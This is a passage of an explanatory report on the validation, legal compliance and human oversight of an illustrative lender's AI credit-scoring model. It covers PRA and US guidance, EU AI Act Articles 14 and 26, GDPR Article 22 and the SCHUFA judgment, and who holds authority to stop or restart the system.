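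Neither regulator cites evidence that one structure catches more faults than the other. A lender without a separate department could use a developer from an unrelated team or hire an outside reviewer. It could also have an independent person check the validator's test results, which the PRA mentions as a way to ensure impartiality. Whichever it chooses, the head of data science should not control the validator's pay. The lender should also look at what past validations changed. If no validation has changed a model in three years, it's more likely that nobody is challenging the developers than that they are exceptionally good.

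### From the request to the test results

Suppose the lender's director learns that nobody has independently reviewed the model since launch and asks for a new validation. In this illustration, the model owner's request covers the scoring model, the referral rules and the 5.6 per cent cut-off.

The PRA makes model owners accountable for giving validators all the information they need. The documentation should describe the data, methods, tests and known limitations well enough for a competent outsider to understand the model, identify its assumptions and reproduce its results. The lender's validator also asks for the monthly monitoring reports, the reviewers' recorded reasons for their decisions, and the underlying data, because a summary includes only what the developers chose to include. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, so a validator's right to demand this material or further tests has to come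 from the firm's own policy.

The validator starts with intended use, because a sound model can do harm when used for the wrong purpose. This model was trained on loans of up to £15,000, but the system may now approve loans of up to £20,000 without human review. The PRA advises firms to assume that a model is riskier when used outside the range of its development data, so the validator records a finding.

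The validator next examines the data and assumptions. The developers used 20,000 past loans, including 1,000 to self-employed borrowers, 80 of whom defaulted. Those 80 cases are the model's only examples of how people like the electrician get into difficulty. The developers also split one set of loans at random into training and test data. In slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA warned that such a split can hide weaknesses because both parts have the same gaps. It added that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in messier conditions. The validator therefore repeats the test on the most recent loans, without filling in missing fields or correcting typing errors.

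To assess conceptual soundness, the validator asks whether the model's design suits its purpose. Developers often answer with explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score. These tools assume that the inputs are unrelated, and the PRA reports that they can rank the inputs wrongly when the inputs are related. An applicant's income, debts and payment history are related, so the validator uses the explanations only as points to investigate. The validator also builds a simpler model for comparison. If the simpler model performs almost as well, the developers have to justify the extra complexity.

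The validator then checks that the live system matches its documentation, a step the PRA calls process verification. The system refers 194 of 200 test applications from self-employed people. The other six applicants described themselves as company directors, a category the rule doesn't cover, and statistical tests on the scores would not have revealed this.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what borrowers did. The data scientists already do this monthly, so the validator repeats some of their calculations and asks whether they chose suitable measures and tolerances. A tolerance is more credible if the team set it before seeing the results. If the model's errors persistently exceed the tolerance, the Federal Reserve and its partners suggest adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

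### Testing the model together with its reviewers

Reviewers make the final decision on 1,200 applications a month, and they may disagree with the model. Validators who test only the model therefore don't learn how good the reviewers' decisions are.

A validator could easily overlook this. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method and excludes simple rules, so neither the rule about self-employed applicants nor the reviewers would count as a model. The UK principles come closer to covering them, because the PRA includes "analysis of overrides" among the tests for monitoring a model. The PRA is mainly concerned with adjustments a firm makes to a model's output, but the same analysis makes sense for individual reviewers. Similarly, US regulators recommend using outcomes to evaluate expert judgement where a model's design relies heavily on it.

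The lender's validator asks where the detection rate of 0.7 came from. The data scientists point to a training exercise in which reviewers corrected 28 of 40 wrong recommendations. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.82, which would put the right cut-off anywhere from 7.0 down to 4.8 per cent. The exercise was also easier than the job. Reviewers had 25 minutes per file instead of 15, half the recommendations were wrong instead of about one in ten, and everybody knew it was a test.

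The validator calculates what would happen if the true rate were lower. The table uses the earlier illustrative costs and false override rate, with 120 of the 1,200 referred recommendations wrong.

| Detection rate (d) | Cut-off | Errors left after review | Monthly saving after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.6% | about 58 | £38,400 |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | about 82 | £14,400 |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | about 106 | −£9,600 |

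Every row uses the same model. If *d* is below 0.38, reviewing these cases costs the lender more than it saves, and no test of the model alone could show that. The validator therefore asks for *d* and *f* to be measured again while reviewers work at their usual speed through an ordinary queue containing the usual share of errors.

The reasons reviewers give for overrides are also evidence about the model. The PRA wants firms to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same limitation point to a flawed design. If many of the lender's overrides mention tools or equipment, the data scientists should try to correct how the model treats these purchases, so that applicants no longer depend on a reviewer noticing these purchases.

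### Approval with conditions

Under the UK principles, validators make recommendations to a separate approval authority, which must ensure that staff act on them. This lender lets its validation team approve the model. The validator could refuse, but reviewers would then have to decide all 10,000 monthly applications. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, and the reviewers have 300 hours a month. The validator instead approves continued use with conditions.

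| Finding (illustrative) | Condition | Evidence needed to close the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not learn from loans above £15,000 | Reviewers decide all larger loans | Accurate predictions for larger loans that borrowers have had time to repay |
| The referral rule misses company directors | The system refers them too | A repeat of the 200 test applications |
| The detection rate comes from an easy exercise | Reviewers get at least 15 minutes per file | New measurements of *d* and *f* within three months |

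The first two conditions add about 80 referrals a month, or 20 hours of work. The reviewers have no spare time, so fixing two faults would worsen the third unless more hours were found. The approval therefore also requires the model owner to find those hours.

The validator considered requiring the data scientists to assume a detection rate of 0.5 until they had better evidence. This would raise the cut-off and send fewer doubtful decisions to a person, even though the assumption seems cautious. Guaranteeing the time for each review protects applicants more directly.

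The model owner is responsible for fixing the faults by the agreed dates, and the validator decides whether the evidence is good enough to close each finding. If they disagree, they pass the dispute to someone with authority over both. The PRA advises firms to track the fixes in the model inventory, their central list of models. If a firm keeps using a material model that has not passed validation, the PRA expects the exception to be temporary and to have senior management's support.

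After approval, the data scientists continue routine monitoring, while the validator checks that this monitoring would reveal a serious problem. The PRA suggests setting measurable triggers for another validation and approving a fallback model in advance, because AI models can deteriorate abruptly. It considers that even six-monthly monitoring may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves. The lender might validate the model again if the measured *d* falls below 0.6 or if referrals exceed 1,400 in a month. The validator should also keep a running total of small changes, since ten updates, each too minor to validate, could together make the model substantially different from the one that was validated.

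### Vendor models with hidden code or data

The Federal Reserve and its partners acknowledge that a vendor may not give a bank its model's code or training data, but say the same principles apply. They say the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and should check its results continuously. The PRA expects firms to make sure the vendor's validation meets their own standards, and then to validate their own use of the product.

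In practice, the validator has to learn about the model from its behaviour. The lender could run 5,000 past applications through it and compare the scores with actual repayments. The applications should be for loans made after the vendor finished training the model, because the training data may include earlier loans. The validator could also submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as whether the applicant is salaried or self-employed, and compare the scores with those from the lender's own simple model.

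These tests show what the model does with the cases the validator thought to try, but not why it does it or how it would treat an unusual applicant the validator didn't anticipate. A vendor can also change its model without telling customers, so the contract should require notice of changes. The lender can check for updates by resubmitting the same 100 applications every month, because any change in the scores would reveal one.

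If too much remains unknown, the validator can restrict how the lender uses the model. For example, the system might approve small loans automatically but send every proposed refusal to a reviewer. Wider US expectations about suppliers are also changing. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a proposal in September, and regulators extended the comment period in November.

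### Later guidance on generative and agentic AI

US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 but promised a request for information on how banks use it. Examiners started asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that these questions had begun during routine examinations. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, many of them presumably too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2.

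The most detailed federal answer so far is *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the OCC issued for its examiners on 4 November. The title is the US government's new name for AI in general, but the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure and a system's authority more than on its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

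The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements either. The framework treats some principles of model risk management as useful for these systems, but lets banks adjust the frequency and independence of validation according to the stakes and how quickly the system changes. It also describes a human on the loop as someone with the "practical ability to intervene". The lender's data scientists don't have that ability for automatic refusals.

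If the lender replaced its scoring model with an agent, the validator would have to examine the agent's actions as well as its recommendations. The validator would need a list of the data and software the agent can use, the steps it may take alone and the situations where it must stop for a person. The validator would then test those limits, for example by giving the agent a file that clearly calls for a refusal and checking that the agent cannot send the refusal letter itself.

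## How compliance teams turn legal duties into requirements and records

A validator can test whether an AI agent is able to send a refusal letter by itself, but somebody first has to decide that it mustn't. Many such limits come from the law, and the compliance team turns them into instructions other teams can follow. Legal texts rarely specify what a reviewer's screen should show or what a log should contain, so the lender's compliance officer works out these details in six steps: identify the duty, interpret it for a particular use, write a testable requirement, give it an owner, specify the record, and check performance.

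For now, suppose the lender's applicants live in the EU. The two laws that matter most there are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

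The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the provider's duty on human oversight, as consolidated in July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

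According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

| Matter | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
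|---|---|---|
| Override | Make it possible | Give staff the authority to use it |
| Knowledge of the system | Make its limits understandable | Assign competent, trained people |
| Automation bias | Enable overseers to stay aware of it | No specific duty, but training and support should address it |
| Stopping | Build a safe way to interrupt the system | Suspend use if there is reason to think it presents a risk |

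A well-designed override function is of little use if managers forbid staff to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers had formal authority to override the categories, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In the terms of the later AI Act, these are mostly failures by the deployer.

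The lender built its model and uses it, so it has the duties of both provider and deployer. If it had bought the model, the vendor would normally be the provider. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division as uneven because the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty about awareness. A reviewer who understands automation bias may still have only five minutes to review a file. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning professionals about a discriminatory AI made little difference, so the compliance officer should not accept an on-screen warning as sufficient.

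### From Article 14 to a working override

The officer starts with the duty that overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", as appropriate and proportionate. The officer enters the duty's exact wording in a register, with the date it takes effect, whether it is binding, and whether it falls on the lender as provider or deployer.

The officer then interprets the duty. For the 1,200 referred applications, the officer takes it to mean that a reviewer must be able to replace the recommendation before the customer hears anything. Nobody can do that for the 8,800 automatic decisions, so the officer relies on the word "reverse" and decides that complaint handlers must be able to change an automatic refusal afterwards. A stricter reading would require the lender to hold automatic refusals overnight so that someone could inspect them. The officer records why the weaker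 reading seems proportionate and notes that its main defect is that it doesn't help applicants who never complain.

The officer's first draft of the requirement is "Reviewers must have meaningful control over the system's outputs." A data scientist couldn't build that, and a tester couldn't show that the system had failed it. The second draft is better:

> The system must not send a decision on any referred application until a reviewer has chosen one. The reviewer must be able to approve or refuse the application, whatever the model recommends and without a manager's consent. The customer must receive the outcome the reviewer chose.

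The data scientists can now build the feature and agree on a test with the officer. A tester overrides the recommendation on 50 practice applications, and the system passes only if all 50 letters match the tester's choices. A separate requirement and test cover the complaint handlers' power to reverse a refusal.

The model owner owns the requirement, and the data science team implements it. If the compliance officer owned it, they would later have to check their own work.

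The record for each case contains the model version and recommendation; the reviewer's name, provisional judgement, final decision and reason; the times the reviewer opened and closed the file; and the letter sent. As far as possible, the system should create this record as people work, because staff who fill in a form at the end of the week will forget or tidy up details. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, recommends similar automatic records for software written by AI agents. If an agent rewrote the code containing a credit approval threshold, Kang's scheme would require a person to approve the plan before the agent wrote anything and authorise the result before it went live. The lender would need similar approvals if it let an agent maintain its referral rules. Kang supports the scheme with analysis and modelling, not a trial at a bank.

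The officer must also decide how long to keep the records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Borrowers can default much later, so data scientists who want to compare overrides with repayments need the records for longer. But the GDPR does not allow firms to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose of processing it requires. The officer might keep the records for the life of the loan plus the time allowed for complaints, write down the reason and set a deletion date.

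Finally, the officer checks performance. In an illustrative first month, reviewers override 106 recommendations. The officer compares every override with the letter sent to the applicant and finds that three applicants received refusals although a reviewer had approved them. An overnight program had replaced the reviewers' decisions with the model's recommendations. Testing with 50 practice cases had not revealed the fault because the tester ran them in the morning and checked the letters that afternoon, before the overnight program ran. The data scientists repair the program, and the lender sends the three applicants the right decision.

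The toolkit in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* translates law into practice in a similar way. Academic researchers and a bank's compliance and software teams agreed on shared terms and a concrete scenario, then turned Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into guiding questions through repeated exchanges. They also looked for information that a firm might be unable to obtain. For example, a firm that builds a hiring system on another company's general-purpose model is responsible for the finished system's compliance, but may lack the technical details needed to demonstrate it. The researchers illustrate the toolkit with a simplified example and leave empirical evaluation to future work.

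### Dates after the 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For Annex III uses, including credit scoring, Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. The lender's current model could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years, while a competitor's new model would have to comply at once.

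It may be hard to tell whether a change is significant. Replacing the scoring model with an agent would surely count, but retraining the same model on newer loans might not. The officer therefore requires the data science team to report every planned change before release, starting well ahead of December 2027. The validators' running total of small changes also helps in judging significance.

The same regulation softened the general duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. Article 26 still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, so the softer rule is not a reason for the lender to cut its reviewers' training.

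### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR already applies to the lender's decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if the applicant never objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their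 point of view and contest the decision.

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

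The CJEU ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection, because if the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, and the bank generally would not be able to.

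Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A credit agency therefore can't tell from its own work alone whether Article 22 applies to it, because that depends partly on how its customers use the scores.

### Automatic decisions and nominal review

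The lender's 8,800 automatic decisions include refusals of the kind the GDPR's preamble describes. Approvals probably fall under Article 22 too, since a loan contract has legal effects. The lender therefore needs one of the three exceptions.

The lender could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but this is harder to argue when reviewers already decide 1,200 applications a month. The lender can reply that its reviewers don't have the hours to decide all 10,000. In SCHUFA, the court did not decide whether volume or cost makes automation necessary.

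Explicit consent requires a real choice, so an applicant who declines automation should be able to get a decision from a person. If 5 per cent of the 8,800 applicants a month declined, reviewers would have 440 more files, or 110 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The officer has to ask the model owner where those hours would come from before approving the wording of the consent form.

Referred cases are outside Article 22 if a reviewer actually decides them. But a reviewer might just glance at each recommendation and press "confirm". The EDPS considers a decision effectively automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system operates autonomously. The EDPS states that its paper does not interpret the law, so this is advice about good practice.

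An applicant could also use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the model's recommendation is the real decision if reviewers follow it in almost all cases. A court might not agree, because the CJEU was dealing with a score that passed between two companies and left neither able to explain it. The lender has both the model and the reviewers, so it does not face that problem.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that review is nominal either. In the earlier illustrative figures, competent reviewers override 106 of 1,200 recommendations and follow the other 91 per cent, mostly because the model is right. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing domestic violence risk, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS concludes only that such a figure raises questions about independent judgement. The officer therefore also checks how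 long reviewers had the files open, which documents they read and whether they recorded a judgement before seeing the recommendation.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations would follow. Until those negotiations produce a new law, the officer works from the existing Article 22 and lists the proposal in the register as pending.

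### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

If the applicants live in the UK, the officer needs a different entry, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the new test, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, as a credit score does.

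The clerk who had 20 seconds to press "approve" would probably fail this test, because the clerk's involvement changed nothing and relied only on the model's output. A reviewer who reads the electrician's bank statements and can approve the loan would probably pass. The statute leaves much to judgement in the cases between these two, though it allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

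Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. Unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health data, UK law generally allows significant automated decisions if the firm provides safeguards. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The lender could therefore automate its 8,800 UK decisions without relying on contract or consent. It would also have less reason to employ the clerk, because it would face lighter restrictions if it admitted that a decision was automated.

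### What the EDPS asks of oversight

The EDPS supervises how EU institutions use personal data and has no authority over a private lender, but its paper is useful to the compliance officer because it is far more specific than the legislation. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm. The paper focuses on real-time oversight.

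The paper adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions and adds measures that would help satisfy them. Overseers need enough time, decent working conditions and the freedom to override the system without fearing the consequences. Their training should cover how the system works, examples of its mistakes, the actions and tools available to them, and the purpose of their work. They also need criteria for a good decision when a case has no clear right answer.

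Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, shows why training alone is not enough. Staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because policies and targets rewarded volume. A rule giving the lender's reviewers at least 15 minutes per file should therefore also ban any target or bonus that requires them to work faster.

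The EDPS recommends regular external audits of the people as well as the system. If there are too many decisions to check individually, it accepts sampling but warns that the decisions have already taken effect and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. The sample should cover different groups and include more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

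For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests a second reviewer, who can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case at the same time without seeing that decision. Judging the case separately better protects against one reviewer's bias spreading to the other. Doing this for all 1,200 referrals would take the lender another 300 hours a month, so the officer might require it only for refusals of the largest loans.

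With these details, the officer can fill in more of the register. The entries below are illustrative.

| Duty | Requirement | Owner | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign competent people (AI Act, Article 26) | New reviewers study 20 past model errors and pass a practice exercise before deciding live cases | Model owner | Training dates, exercise results |
| Inform applicants (AI Act, Article 26) | Every application form states that AI helps to decide | Model owner | Dated copies of the form |
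| Human intervention (GDPR, Article 22) | A person who can change the result re-examines each contested automatic refusal within five working days | Head of complaints | Request, evidence read, outcome |
| Explain the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | On request, applicants receive the main factors behind their score in plain language | Head of data science | Explanation sent, model version |

### Financial regulators in Thailand and Singapore

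Some financial regulators outside Europe address human oversight more directly. According to Kang, the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk requires human participation or oversight whenever a firm uses AI for a "strategic" function, such as approving credit, opening accounts or approving transfers. The requirement depends on the function, so it would cover all the lender's loan decisions, even small ones. But because the policy accepts either participation or oversight, a Thai lender would have to work out whether data scientists who watch monthly results count as overseeing an automatic approval, or whether the policy expects somebody closer to the decision.

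Singapore's approach relies more on the firm's own assessment of risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published non-binding principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, and in November 2025 it consulted on broader guidelines for managing AI risk. Under the consultation text, firms would assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then apply proportionate controls, including human oversight. Credit decisions would presumably rate high on impact, but the firm would have to make and defend that assessment itself.

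The Thai regulator has already decided that credit approval needs human involvement, so compliance officers there do not have to persuade the business of this. A Singaporean officer may have to, but could then justify lighter oversight for a £200 overdraft than for a £20,000 loan.

An officer who covers several countries should link each entry in the register to the regulator's own text, because a summary can misstate a duty or its status. Kang's paper, for example, groups the Thai and Singaporean authorities with the UK's PRA and the US OCC as regulators that require human oversight of high-impact decisions. It also refers to SR 11-7 as a current US requirement, although SR 11-7 has been replaced and its replacement is non-binding. Each entry should note whether the text is a draft, final or withdrawn, whether it is binding, and when somebody last checked it. A consultation paper should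 stay marked as a draft until the officer has the final version.

### Broad wording and delayed standards

Firms complain that laws on human oversight leave them unsure how to comply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* argues that the AI Act imposes detailed obligations but offers limited operational guidance. The EDPS warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties. For example, Article 26 does not specify whether 15 minutes is enough to review one of the lender's files, or whether a two-day course makes a reviewer competent. This uncertainty may lead a cautious lender to spend heavily on measures that no authority would have required. It also lets a careless lender describe almost any measure as oversight until someone objects.

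One argument against precise rules is that they would suit few of the systems they covered. The EDPS says there is no one-size-fits-all model, and Article 26 expressly preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources. Fifteen minutes of review may be right for a loan file, too long for a blurred photograph and far too short for a disputed medical claim. A legal minimum review time could also become the norm, even for files that need an hour.

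Article 14 contains one precise rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule is workable because it covers a narrow use in which the main question is always whether the system has identified the right person. But the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate under the law. This suggests that detailed requirements belong in rules or guidance for particular uses, such as consumer credit, more than in a general article.

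EU lawmakers accepted part of the complaint. The amending regulation postpones Article 14, citing late standards and guidance as one reason, but keeps its broad wording. It also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission must now also ask European standards bodies for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws.

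If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, but an international standard creates this presumption only if the EU adopts it for that purpose.

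A finished European standard would provide a presumption of conformity with the design requirements in Article 14, but not with the deployer's duty to assign competent people with authority. A certificate could help show that the override button works, but the lender would still need its own evidence that reviewers have time to use it and that no manager punishes them for doing so.

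## Who holds which role and who may stop the system

The lender's compliance register lists an owner for each requirement, but it doesn't specify who decides when the model owner, the validators and the compliance officer disagree. If the model starts refusing far too many self-employed applicants on a Friday afternoon, somebody at the lender has to know that they may switch it off without waiting for Monday's meeting.

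### Doing, advising, deciding and answering

People who say they are "responsible" for a model can mean that they work on it, must be consulted about it, make decisions about it, or answer for its results. Many firms clarify these roles in a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), which usually treats the accountable person as the one who decides. For AI oversight, decision-making power and accountability are worth separating, because a firm may want several people to have the power to stop a system but only one who must explain why it kept running.

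When a lender changes the referral cut-off, a data scientist does most of the work by calculating the new figure. The validator and the compliance officer give their views, and the model owner decides. If the change harms applicants, the owner has to explain it to the board. The compliance officer is entitled to a reply but can't veto the change. The lender should put this in writing, because people who are asked for their opinion often assume that their consent is needed.

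### Six decisions at the lender

The table shows an example allocation. It adds one role, the chief risk officer, who is in charge of risk across the whole lender and whose rulings bind both the business and the validators.

| Decision | Does the work | Consulted | May decide | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the model | Validators | Model owner, data science, compliance | Head of validation | Head of validation |
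| Change the referral cut-off | Data scientists | Validation, compliance, a senior reviewer | Model owner | Model owner |
| Override a case | Case reviewer | A colleague, if the reviewer wishes | Case reviewer | Case reviewer |
| Accept a validation finding | Data scientists examine the fault | The validator who found it | Model owner | Model owner |
| Suspend the model | Data scientists | Nobody beforehand | Model owner or the head of data science, validation or compliance | Model owner |
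| Restart the model | Data scientists repair it and validators test it | Model owner, compliance, whoever stopped it | Chief risk officer | Chief risk officer |

The head of validation is accountable for approving the model because the model owner wants it launched and the data scientists built it. But a validator who has approved a model may be slow to find fault with it later, so a different validator should lead the next validation. A larger lender could follow the UK principles and make a separate authority responsible for approval.

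The model owner sets the cut-off because only the owner can also change the reviewers' hours. Lowering the cut-off without adding hours would shorten every review.

A case reviewer is accountable for an override because nobody else has read the file. The reviewer is responsible for their judgement and the reason they recorded, but not for whether the borrower repays or how good the model's recommendation was.

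The model owner accepts or rejects a validation finding, because the repair will use the owner's budget and staff. Accepting a finding means agreeing that the fault exists and committing to fix it by a set date. If the owner rejects the finding, the dispute goes to the chief risk officer.

### Stop authority

Stop authority is the right to suspend or restrict an AI system without prior permission. The AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but they can choose who suspends it.

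At the lender, the model owner is accountable if the system keeps running when it should have been stopped. But the owner loses lending income during every suspension, so the heads of data science, validation and compliance may each stop the model too, though they must record a reason. If the lender punished people for stops that turned out to be unnecessary, they would hesitate to stop the model again. Internal auditors may not stop the model, because they could not independently assess a suspension they had ordered.

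The person deciding whether to stop the system must also consider the backlog. In this illustration, the model decides 440 applications automatically each working day and refuses 100 of them. Stopping it completely for two days would leave 880 applications waiting, which would take 220 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Referrals already fill the reviewers' 300 hours a month. If the lender held back only the automatic refusals over the same two days, 200 applications would wait, and reviewing them would take 50 hours.

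A partial stop is easier to order on a Friday afternoon, so the lender should build one in advance. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar case in radiology, where a clinical lead suspends an AI tool only for the conditions it is misreading. The lender still needs a full stop, because if a data supplier had started reporting double people's true incomes, the approvals would be the dangerous decisions.

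Some work has to continue even when the system is stopped. In Gaube and colleagues' example from air traffic control, front-line controllers and their supervisors can both disable a malfunctioning system immediately, but the controllers must then guide the aircraft without it. The authority to stop the system therefore depends on controllers keeping the skill to do the job unaided. Gaube and colleagues also list unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as a risk.

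Restarting can be slower than stopping, because the model poses no danger while it is off. The model owner has a financial reason to hurry, and whoever stopped the model may want to prove the stop was justified. The chief risk officer has no lending target and did not build or approve the model, so they are better placed to judge whether the repair works.

### The oversight template, filled in for the lender

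Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording arrangements like these. The first part describes the task: its goals and risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second part describes the oversight of that task, with fields for its goals, technology, personnel and organisation. The personnel field covers each overseer's skills, authority, duties and intentions. The third part sets out the process in four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. An organisation completes the second and third parts separately for each layer of oversight it uses, and can leave out fields that don't apply.

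A short version for the lender could look like this, with validation added as a layer of its own. The entries are illustrative.

| | Case reviewers | Data science team | Validation team | Compliance team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Correct wrong recommendations in referred cases | Detect drift and errors affecting groups of applicants | Find weaknesses that the developers missed | Make practice match the law |
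| Personnel and authority | Three reviewers, who can approve or refuse any referred case | Two data scientists, whose head can suspend the model | Two validators, whose head can suspend the model | One officer, whose head can suspend the model |
| Monitoring | Every referred file, before the decision goes out | Scores and refusals daily, repayments monthly | Monitoring reports every quarter and after major changes | Complaints weekly, a sample of files monthly |
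| Intervention | Override, and report repeated errors | Propose a new cut-off, retrain or suspend | Raise a finding, demand further tests or suspend | Require a correction or suspend |

By filling in the second row, the lender could find that the four people who may stop the system all work Monday to Friday, while the model sends refusals all weekend. The lender could then draw up a weekend rota or hold automatic refusals until Monday.

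In Gaube and colleagues' own hiring example, both the technician and the compliance officers may stop the system that scores interviews, while the hiring manager may only ignore its score. The entries don't assign anyone to restart the system or specify what happens if the technician wants it on and the compliance officers want it off. The template has fields for authority and escalation, but a team can complete them without noticing either gap. A table of decisions makes the missing restart role harder to overlook because restarting has its own row.

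Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They filled it in themselves, in small teams with relevant expertise, and found that it revealed risks they might otherwise have overlooked. They did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

### What interviews show about unclear roles

People who work with AI in finance describe uncertainty about roles as a serious obstacle. Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, France and Switzerland for *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services*. Their list of nine non-technical barriers to responsible AI begins with determining who is responsible for what. Seven interviewees used words such as "tricky", "hardest" or "biggest risk" about accountability, and five of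 them raised the subject unprompted.

Some of this went beyond roles inside the firm. An insurer's chief technology officer wondered who would be liable if somebody tampered with a self-driving car's response to a defaced stop sign. Four interviewees called AI a "black box", which makes it hard to trace a bad result to anyone. Others complained that suppliers switch on AI features by default and that there is no workable way to share responsibility with them. One Dutch organisation blocked Microsoft's generative AI tools for this reason and enabled them only after its staff had spent six months assessing the risks. A table of decision rights would help with confusion between the lender's own teams, but suppliers' duties have to go into contracts.

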